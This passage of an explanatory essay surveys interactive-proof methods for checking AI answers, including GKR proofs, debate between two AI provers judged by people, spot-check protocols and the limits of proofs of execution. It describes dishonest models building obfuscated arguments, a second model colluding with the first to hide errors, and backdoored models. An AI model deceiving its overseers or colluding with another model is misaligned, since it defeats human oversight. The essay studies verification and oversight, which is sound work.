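GKR could in principle extend the method to answers without short certificates, as long as an efficient computation with a shallow circuit produces them. The honest GKR prover can also generate as many training examples as necessary. But a neural network is badly suited to producing GKR proofs. A proof for 100 layers of about a million gates has 4,000 rounds, with three numbers per round. A model that got each of these 12,000 numbers right with probability 99.99% would complete only about 30% of its proofs. Amit and colleagues also prove, under simplifying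 assumptions, a bound on the number of training examples their method needs that grows with the square of the proof's length.

Conventional prover software calculates these numbers exactly, so it makes more sense to let the model give the answer and the software prove it. The software doesn't even need the model, because GKR requires a circuit that computes the right answer, and running that circuit gives the answer directly. Models are more useful for problems where a certificate is easy to check but no efficient method of finding one is known. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as an example.

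### Questions that only people can answer

A company might ask a model to draft a contract with 10,000 clauses, each of which has to be fair. No program defines "fair", and the best available test is to ask a lawyer. Complexity theorists call such a source of answers a black-box oracle, because nobody can look inside it.

Sum-check doesn't work with a black-box oracle. In the earlier example, the verifier finished by evaluating the polynomial at the point (5, 3, 2), which it could do because it had a formula. Suppose a lawyer has to judge eight clauses instead, numbered from 000 to 111. The lawyer can judge clause 101, but there is no clause (5, 3, 2) to judge. The eight judgments have a multilinear extension, but its value at that point is a weighted sum of all eight, so the verifier would have to ask for every one. A commitment stops the prover from changing its list of judgments later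 but doesn't show that the lawyer would agree with them.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary black box (an oracle). *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have since proved that no interactive proof can work for every such computation. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. The contract is such a case, because one unfair clause among 10,000 makes the claim "every clause is fair" false.

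### Two provers instead of one

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a second prover. One AI model defends the claim that the contract is fair, and the other tries to refute it. If clause 6,213 is unfair, the second model identifies it, and the lawyer has to read only that clause. For a longer argument, the first model writes out its reasoning in small steps and the second picks a step to dispute. This resembles refereed delegation, except that a person judges the disputed step.

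They prove that a fixed number of human judgments is enough, however long the computation is. The honest model needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. They also prove a version of the theorem for human judgments that vary at random, and they checked its main result in Lean.

The theorem relies on assumptions that may not hold in practice:

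- The reasoning has to break down into steps that people could judge, given enough time.
- The models have to be good at predicting what people would say, because they can't ask a person at every step.
- One of the two models has to argue honestly and be capable of finding the other's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues doubt the last assumption in particular. The two models may have different abilities, and training may not make either of them honest. A dishonest model may also construct an argument so complicated that the honest model can't find the mistake in it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

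People judge disputes only during training. When the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust the first model's answer unless the second objects. If the second model misses the same errors as the first, or cooperates with it, it will not object to a wrong answer.

### When one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people whether its chatbot is polite, and 700 say no. The company would have to change at least 200 answers to report a majority for "yes". An auditor who asks 14 randomly chosen people again will find at least one false answer about 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues combine spot checks like this with a proof that the company computed everything else correctly. Their protocol also works when later questions depend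 on earlier answers.

They argue that most uses of human judgment should have this tolerance anyway, because people make mistakes. A task can also gain some tolerance if several people answer each question and their majority answer is used. This protects the contract against one careless lawyer, but a prover that misreports the majority answer on a single clause will probably still escape a spot check.

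A single prover is also enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point. The verifier then needs to query the oracle only once, at a random point. A public database can be put in this form, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgment.

All these protocols rely on people to correctly judge the questions they receive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a setting in which a fallible person questions a model about its answer. Earlier guarantees for such conversations assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds. Without independence, repetition may barely reduce the error, because a person who falls for a clever argument once will probably fall for it again.

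### Is a proof of execution enough?

People who say that these proofs show only that a program ran correctly have a good argument, even when there is a precise specification. The proof shows that a checker ran correctly, but someone still has to decide whether the checker tests the right thing. The specification can also omit something important. If it requires only that a program sort a list correctly, a program that also sends a copy of the list to a stranger would satisfy it. And if people already have an efficient program that computes the right answer, they can run it themselves instead of using an AI model.

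But that last objection doesn't hold when finding an answer is much harder than checking it. A model may be the only practical way to find a mathematical proof, a working timetable or a program that meets a strict specification, while the checker can be short enough for people to read. A proof of a program's result can also help someone who lacks the data or computing power to run the program.

The case for relying on a well-chosen statement is strongest for problems like finding the greatest common divisor, where the verifier does two divisions, two multiplications and an addition. No wrong answer can pass, whoever made the model and whatever backdoor it contains. The user still has to trust those five steps of school arithmetic, but that is much better than trusting millions of weights that nobody understands.

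How far this extends depends on how much of an answer people can specify. A medical chatbot might recommend a drug and calculate the dose from the patient's weight. It could prove that the dose follows a published formula, and the patient could check the proof without trusting the model. But the best available proof for the recommendation itself would probably show only which model made it, and a doctor would still have to decide whether it was right.
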